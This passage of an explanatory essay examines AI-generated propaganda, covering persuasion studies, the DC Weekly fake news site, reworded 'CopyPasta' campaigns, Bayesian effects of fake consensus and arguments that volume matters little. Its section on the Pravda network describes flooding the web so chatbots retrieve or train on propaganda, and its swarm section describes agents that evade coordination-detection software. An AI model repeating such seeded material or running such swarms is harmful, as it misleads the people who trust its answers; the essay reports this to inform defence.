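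Article 50 would add little, since people who use a writing assistant already know they are using one. The marking rule exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, and it is debatable whether that exemption covers software that supplies half an opinion. The duty to disclose AI-generated text does not apply to people acting in a private capacity, so the Act does not require Ruth to mention the assistant if she sends her letter to the local paper. Article 50 also does not require the assistant's maker to tell her which side its suggestions favoured.

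## AI-written propaganda at scale

If Ruth sends the local paper her letter about the main street, it will come from a real resident even if software supplied some of the words, but the same software could write two hundred letters from residents who don't exist. Covert propaganda, in which the sponsor hides behind invented people or outlets, is much older than LLMs, but it used to require a lot of writers. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people working on the 2016 American election, and at their peak they published almost 1,000 items a week.

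### Whether readers can tell the difference

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared propaganda written by GPT-3, an early LLM, with propaganda from real covert campaigns. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to such campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate, and had it write three versions.

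In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of six topics and rated the main claims of the other four without reading about them. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 version. Excluding two of GPT-3's 18 articles that failed to make the intended point raised its figure to 45.6%, and the remaining gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda could easily be due to chance.

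GPT-3 did slightly better, at 46.4%, when the researchers gave it cleaner English to work from. Taking only the most persuasive of those three articles on each topic raised the figure to 52.7%, above that of the original propaganda. But the researchers seem to have chosen these articles using the same ratings they then reported, so some probably came out on top by chance. If readers were split evenly, about 390 people read each article, and chance alone could add up to about 2 points to the best of three.

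A larger and more recent study found that people were only slightly more likely to believe a headline if AI wrote it. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) surveyed 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Each person rated eight headlines about the war in Ukraine, four written by AI and four by people. Half of the headlines were false. Participants rated 47% of the AI headlines and 44% of the human ones as mostly or completely real. Whether a headline was true made more difference, as participants rated 57% of the true headlines and 34% of the false ones as mostly or completely real.

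The small advantage for AI may come from the particular headlines used, and the earlier studies that Stefkovics and Gere review had conflicting results. In one, people rated GPT-3's false tweets as more accurate than false tweets by humans. In another, people found fake news about COVID-19 less believable when AI wrote it than when humans did.

### Clumsy writing as a warning sign

The original propaganda in Goldstein's experiment contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of readers thought it was well written. Readers were at least as likely to say that GPT-3's articles were well written and that the author's first language seemed to be English.

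Errors like these used to tell readers something about the source. Suppose 30% of covert foreign articles contain clumsy English, compared with 5% of genuine local ones. Finding clumsy English in an article should then multiply the odds that it is covert propaganda by six. Finding none should lower those odds by about a quarter, because:

0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74

If the propagandists start using an LLM and their error rate also falls to 5%, both ratios become 1, and readers can no longer use the quality of the English to judge where the article came from. Those who still find clean prose reassuring will lower their suspicion by a quarter for no good reason. They may not notice, since text that is easy to read tends to seem true.

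AI's fluent English matters most to propaganda operators who couldn't write it themselves. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied how people in Taiwan and India make online propaganda or defend against it. They found that AI was useful for communicating across languages and for getting past both human readers and detection software.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

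DC Weekly posed as an American news site with fictional journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operators used it to launder false stories, publishing them on a respectable-looking site so that others would pick them up. One story claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Most of the site's articles were ordinary news taken from elsewhere, probably to help the invented stories blend in.

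Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected the site's articles before the operation became public and analysed the 22,889 published between April and November 2023. They could date the site's first use of AI almost to the day. Until 20 September, every article was nearly word for word the same as one from a handful of other sites, such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. From that date the wording was new, but many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story published elsewhere that day. One article from the first day ended with a note that GPT-3 had generated it.

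The operators accidentally left traces of their instructions in other articles. One contained a remark about a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government, and another contained a remark that it favoured Republicans. Some contained a score for the story's importance, so the operators were apparently also using AI to choose what to publish.

After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They had no similar site without AI for comparison, so they can't rule out that another change at the same time caused the increase. The increase is also slightly odd because the site had been copying and pasting articles, which already takes very little time. Perhaps choosing the stories had taken up most of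 the operators' time.

The evidence that the site covered more topics is mixed. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article dealt with each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the article devoted to topic *i*. Entropy is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as it spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. But an average over separate articles measures how mixed each article is. A site that published 28 single-topic articles, each on a different topic, would have an average entropy of zero despite its broad coverage. Calculating the entropy of all the articles together would be a better test of the site's diversity.

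The change in sources is more convincing. The operators could now translate Russian state media and take stories from Fox News, using AI to add the slant they wanted. The site also gave more attention to crime and guns, even after the researchers adjusted for its coverage of Israel and Ukraine, though they acknowledge that this shift may have been accidental.

Wack and colleagues tested persuasiveness by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site switched to AI rewriting and ten published after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible either way. The older articles were copied from established partisan outlets, so the AI rewrites were roughly as persuasive as professional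 writing.

The rewriting also removed a check that any reader could have made. Before September 2023, pasting a sentence from DC Weekly into a search engine would have turned up the original. When the researchers searched for snippets from later articles, they found nothing. Investigators identified the site, but its operators quickly set up several more like it.

### Many sources instead of one

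All the claims Ruth's chatbot makes come from one source, so she can discount them all if she learns who is behind it. She loses this simple remedy when a campaign spreads the same material across many accounts and websites.

AI also makes repetition harder to recognise. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post an identical message so that people see it repeatedly. Anyone who notices the identical wording can guess that the posts are coordinated. If an LLM rewords the message for each account, readers still see the claim repeatedly, which tends to make it seem truer, but the wording no longer shows that the posts have a common origin.

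People also respond to how many others seem to hold a view. *Is Two Better than One?* (2019) describes an experiment in which three strong arguments persuaded people more when three different speakers gave them than when one speaker gave all three. With weak arguments, the result was the opposite. This suggests that people think harder about arguments that appear to come from several people, so fake speakers can persuade even people who don't blindly follow a crowd.

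Ordinarily it makes sense to give weight to agreement, because people who reach the same conclusion separately are less likely to be wrong. But the benefit depends heavily on their being separate. Suppose five strangers each tell Ruth that a street closure hurt shops in their town. An honest stranger would say this 60% of the time if closures generally hurt shops and 40% of the time if they don't. If Ruth is sure that all five are real and independent, their agreement should multiply her odds that closures hurt shops by:

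(0.6 / 0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6

That would take her from 50% to 88%. Now suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that one operator invented all five, in which case they would agree whatever the truth. The figure becomes:

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4⁵) ≈ 1.6

This brings her confidence to only 61%, barely more than the 58% she should reach after hearing from one stranger she suspects equally. A small chance of fabrication removes most of the value of agreement, and a reader who ignores it will be far too confident.

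Large volumes of text can also exhaust fact-checkers. DC Weekly published an average of about 94 articles a day over the eight months. If each took an hour to check, keeping up with this one site would take about 16 people working 40 hours a week. Fact-checkers can avoid almost all of that work by finding out who runs the site, as the investigators did. This works less well against a campaign that uses many accounts with no visible connection, because discovering one doesn't discredit the rest.

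### The Pravda network and chatbots' answers

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), which reports an investigation by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The network doesn't appear to be designed to attract many human readers. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder.

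Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspect that the operators publish all this so that chatbots will repeat it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they call the tactic "LLM grooming". A developer could collect the articles as training data, or a chatbot could find one while searching the web to answer a question. NewsGuard's description, quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which fits web search.

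NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and counted about 33% of the answers as repeating disinformation. The Al Jazeera opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* objects that NewsGuard didn't release its prompts, designed two-thirds of them to provoke falsehoods, and counted some answers as disinformation even though they included warnings that the claims were unverified.

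In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. In a test described in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot both dismissed two of NewsGuard's stories as false.

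Both studies used questions on subjects where the researchers expected trouble, so neither figure describes ordinary use. If one question in a thousand touched on such a story, a 33% failure rate would affect one answer in 3,000, and a 5% rate would affect one in 20,000. These failures would be rare, but chatbots answer so many questions that they could still affect a lot of people.

Alyukov and colleagues think the failures they found came mostly from data voids, topics that reliable sources have hardly covered. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only propaganda. Lawfare similarly describes how false stories that have spread through fringe outlets can end up in chatbots' answers even when nobody intended them to.

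The two explanations overlap. A newly invented story falls in a data void because no reliable outlet has had a reason to mention it. An operator could create the void by inventing the story and then fill it with 150 copies. To find out whether grooming had also affected the models, researchers could ask the same questions with web search switched off. If the false answers disappeared, the problem would lie in what the chatbot retrieved, and developers could reduce it by being more selective about sources.

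Either way, the person asking is in a worse position than a visitor to one of the sites, who can at least see that the page is unfamiliar and poorly laid out. Someone who reads the same claim in a chatbot's answer doesn't see the page unless they follow the links, and may trust the claim as much as they normally trust the chatbot.

### AI swarms

So far, these operations have used AI mostly to produce or rewrite text, and people have presumably handled the rest. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of campaigns that would largely run themselves. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. The agents would also adapt to people's reactions as they went, need little human oversight and be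 able to work on several platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about what they call "synthetic consensus". A swarm of AI accounts could join many unconnected communities, raise the same idea in each in the local style, and like its own posts. People who belonged to several of these communities would then see what looked like agreement among groups that normally disagree. The swarm could also test huge numbers of variations and keep whatever worked. Because the accounts would write differently from one another and post at different times, they could escape software that looks for suspiciously similar behavior.

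The paper describes these harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments respond. Some elements of them already exist. Defenders in Taiwan told Daepp and colleagues that they saw deception as part of a wider effort to distort how common certain views appear online. In India, by contrast, creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested whether small models, which run on ordinary computers, could consistently maintain a political persona, and concluded that fully automated propaganda production was within reach. But producing posts is only part of what a swarm would have to do. The covert Reddit experiment came closer to a swarm, though it used only 13 accounts for most of its run and had a person review every comment.

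| Activity | Status | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to fill a fake news site | Observed at DC Weekly | How many people read it |
| Mass republishing that may target chatbots | Observed in the Pravda network | The operators' intentions |
| Chatbots repeating such material | Observed in tests | The cause, and the rate in ordinary use |
| Making a view look more common than it is | Reported by defenders in Taiwan | How much AI adds |
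| Small models keeping up invented personas | Demonstrated in tests | Whether anyone would pay attention |
| Swarms that adapt and create false consensus by themselves | Forecast | Whether platforms would stop them, and whether they would change opinions |

### Why most propaganda reaches few people

*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay about the national elections of 2023 and 2024, makes the best case against worrying about volume. Misinformation has to reach people before it can affect them, and their attention is already taken up by other content. The internet had plenty of false content before LLMs, and hardly anyone saw most of it. The people who consume it tend to be a small group who seek it out, and they could already find enough. Producing more therefore has little effect unless there is unmet demand.

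On this view, better writing doesn't help much either, because people care more about who is speaking. They trust a blurry phone video that the BBC has verified more than a flawless one from a stranger. People who want to mislead voters still use crude methods, such as putting an old photograph in a new context, because these work well enough. Repetition also has less effect outside the laboratory than one might expect. In one study, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

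*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* treats the total effect of a message as roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Suppose a typical post reaches 1,000 people and moves them by half a point. If AI doubled its persuasiveness, it would have the same total effect as an ordinary post that reached 2,000 people. To match one that reached 100,000, it would have to move each of its 1,000 readers by 50 points. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments found AI more persuasive than expert humans, accept that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion.

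Evidence from earlier operations supports the sceptics. Schroeder and colleagues themselves note that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts in 2016, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The first operations known to use LLMs didn't do clearly better. In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert campaigns that had used its models and placed none above the second of six levels on a scale of reach, though it could assess only the campaigns it had caught.

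*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still see little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to achieve. AI should make the biggest difference to groups that previously lacked the means to produce propaganda, and to governments that can build their preferred narratives into AI models.

### When volume could still matter

These arguments are strong against the idea that AI text will sway a national election just by being plentiful or well written. They are weaker where AI also increases exposure. Reach is very uneven, partly because a few posts spread widely and nearly all the others fail, so operators have a reason to publish more. If each post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading widely, an operator who publishes 1,000 a week has about a 10% chance of at least one success each week. Publishing 2.4 times as many,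 which was DC Weekly's increase, raises this to about 21%. That assumes the extra posts are as likely to succeed as the earlier ones, which may not be true if they compete for the same readers.

An operation can also reach people through a person or chatbot with a bigger audience. Members of Congress repeated the yacht story, and the Pravda network would gain reach in the same way whenever a chatbot cited one of its pages. Visitor numbers for the original site are then a poor measure of how many people saw the claim. But wider reach doesn't guarantee persuasion, and Wack and colleagues did not measure whether the yacht story changed anyone's mind.

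The 754 advertisements aren't a perfect test of a false crowd, either. Voters generally know that a campaign paid for an advertisement, so seeing hundreds of them doesn't suggest that hundreds of people agree. An experiment on synthetic consensus would need to show people the same arguments from one account, twenty real accounts, or twenty accounts run by one operator, then ask how many people they think hold the view. Some operators may not need to persuade anyone. Schroeder and colleagues point out that exposing a fake campaign can spread nearly as much confusion as the campaign itself, and that a swarm could harass journalists or politicians until they withdrew from public life.

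A small place with little news coverage is probably easier to influence than a country. *Don't Panic Yet* acknowledges that AI content could have more impact where few other messages circulate. If forty residents of Ruth's town discuss the street closure online and someone adds twenty invented ones, a third of the apparent participants are fake, and no national newspaper will investigate.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for signs of coordination between accounts instead of trying to judge which posts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten their checks on who is using them as AI improves. Both measures would replace a check that readers can no longer make themselves, but they would also make it harder for people with good reasons for anonymity to speak. A local newspaper that receives two hundred letters about the main street can check them more easily,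 by phoning the people who signed them before it prints them.
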